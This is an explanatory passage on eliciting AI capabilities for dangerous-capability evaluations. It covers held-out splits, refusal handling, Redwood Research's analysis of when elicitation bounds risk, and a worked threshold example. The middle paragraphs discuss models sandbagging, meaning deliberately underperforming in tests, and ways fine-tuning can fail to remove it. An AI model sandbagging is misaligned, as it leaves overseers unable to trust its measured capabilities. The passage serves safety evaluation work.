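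As a starting point, the International Network suggests that evaluators set aside two to five questions for exploration, then use 70% to 80% of the benchmark for tuning and 20% to 30% for the final score. On a benchmark of 200 questions, the final set would have only 40 to 60, which gives a standard error of 6 to 7 percentage points for an accuracy near 67%. That is too imprecise for many decisions. The Network also notes that the number of questions matters more than the percentage, and an evaluator who needs a precise final score should hold back more questions.

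METR's 2024 guidelines distinguish "spurious" failures, such as a refusal or a bug that cuts off the instructions, from real ones, such as faulty reasoning about a technical idea. METR advises evaluators to correct spurious failures, even on the test tasks, or count them as successes. It advises them to try to reduce real failures during development but leave any that remain in the final test. METR described these guidelines as informed guesses because it had not yet carried out a full evaluation with them.

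Kelly and colleagues counted refusals as failures. Claude Opus 5.5 refused in 1.6% of responses, which lowered its strictest score from 67.4% to 63.0%. Counting refusals this way makes sense for a benchmark of harmless everyday questions, since a refusal doesn't help someone who needs an answer. METR's approach makes more sense for dangerous abilities, because an attacker may find a way around the refusal.

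Nobody has settled how much elicitation effort is enough. AISI considers the skills, knowledge and computing resources of different attackers when it designs elicitation experiments. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, similarly aims to match the effort a motivated attacker would make. It notes that further improvement is always possible, so elicitation has no clear stopping point. The paper says that making more effort than the attacker would is probably too conservative, and it calls the right amount an open question.

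METR's later practice combines a generous standard set-up with checks for missed ability. For GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR allowed 32 million tokens per attempt and estimated a time horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes. The gains beyond 5 million tokens were modest, and OpenAI's own Codex scaffold appeared to do worse. METR also relied on, but did not verify, OpenAI's assurance that OpenAI had shared any elicitation technique known to improve performance drastically.

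METR also calculated the time horizon of a "composite" agent that matched the best-performing agent on every task, and got about 10 hours. METR warned that this figure greatly overestimates real performance, because it is based on the luckiest result for each task, selected after the fact. The same problem would arise if an evaluator chose the best configuration separately for each question.

### When elicitation bounds risk

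A search over settings gives a lower bound on what a model can do, but to show that a model is safe, a developer needs an upper bound on how dangerous it could be. Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* explains what else must be true for elicitation to provide an upper bound. It distinguishes the risk that people will get more out of the model than the evaluators did from the risk that the model will perform better in real use than in the test.

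To test how dangerous a model could be when people misuse it, a red team (testers who act as attackers) tries to get dangerous performance from it. The result is a reasonable bound on what real attackers could get if the team has more labour and skill than they do. Redwood Research gives the example of 100 full-time contractors standing in for terrorists who act alone. The contractors are probably more numerous and more skilled than the terrorists.

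This argument applies only while conditions stay the same. Better scaffolds and training methods will appear, and no red team can match the whole machine-learning research community. A developer that keeps the model on its own servers can repeat the tests as methods improve and respond to what it finds, but a developer that has published the weights can't take them back.

A search over settings is well suited to this part of the argument because it automates some of what a red team would do by hand. Testing a single fixed configuration is suitable only if attackers can use no other.

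The danger from the model itself is harder to bound. Some input in real use might bring out an ability that the model did not show in testing, perhaps because it was sandbagging. One approach is to prompt a "helpful-only" version, which the developer has trained to comply with every request. To get a bound this way, the developer has to list the ways the model might underperform, argue that the training removed most of them, and show that the rest are unlikely.

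The alternative is to fine-tune the model on the dangerous task. This works only if a model that would underperform on the test tasks would also underperform on the training tasks, and if training penalises and removes the underperformance. Either condition can fail. The first fails, for example, if a developer trains on five of ten dangerous tasks and the model sandbags on only one of the other five, because training would then have no sandbagging to correct.

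Human demonstrations may also teach a model to perform worse than it could. On one set of AI research tasks, AI agents checked their scores about eight times as often as human experts did, so copying the humans might have held them back.

Redwood Research thought that models at the time could not sandbag selectively, and that prompting a helpful-only model was therefore enough. A developer would need new evidence to assume the same about a newer model. Tests on models with deliberately hidden abilities can provide some of that evidence, but a model that learned to sandbag by itself might respond differently.

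### A score near a threshold

Suppose a developer's policy requires extra safeguards for any model that can score 70% on a test of hacking knowledge. The evaluator uses 200 of the test's 500 questions for tuning and holds back the other 300. The default configuration scores 64% on the held-out questions. The best of 50 trial configurations scores 71% on the tuning questions and 67% on the held-out ones.

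The 71% is the highest of 50 noisy scores, so it does not show that the model has reached the threshold. Selection bias could easily explain the fall to 67%, and so could chance, since the difference between a score on 200 questions and a score on 300 others has a standard error of about 4 points.

The 67% score has a 95% interval from 62% to 72%. A configuration with a true accuracy of exactly 70% would score 67% or less about one time in seven, so the evaluator can't rule out that the tested configuration reaches the threshold. It is also unclear whether tuning helped, since by Wang's rule of thumb the 3-point gain has an interval from about −2 to 8 points.

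An evaluator who ran only the default settings might have wrongly reported that the model was safely under the 70% threshold, because the whole interval, from 59% to 69%, is below it. But the interval accounts only for chance error, not for the possibility that other settings would do better.

Testing on more questions would help with part of the problem. If the tuned configuration still scored 67% on about 950 held-out questions, the upper end of its interval would fall just below 70%. That would show that this configuration performs below 70%, but it would not rule out a higher score with a better scaffold or a fine-tuned version of the model.

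If most users keep the default settings, 64% is the best estimate of how well the model does in ordinary use. If a rival model scored 68% after the same amount of tuning, the evaluator couldn't tell which model was better. If the threshold refers to an attacker for whom pass@k is the right measure, the model may well be above 70% already.

This result doesn't establish whether the model can reach 70%, so whether the safeguards should apply depends on what the policy requires to be shown. They don't apply if someone must first show that the model reaches 70%, but they do if the developer must show that it can't. The second rule is more suitable for dangerous abilities, because an attacker may find a better configuration than the evaluator did.

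That rule needs a margin below the threshold. *Safety Cases* (2024) argues that tests of dangerous capabilities are conservative only when developers demonstrate a large margin of safety, since later improvements such as better scaffolds could make a model more dangerous. Suppose independent teams had raised the evaluator's best held-out score on similar models by up to 5 points. The top of the interval would then have to be below 65%, which on 300 questions means a held-out score of about 59% or less. At 67%, the model in this example would need the safeguards.
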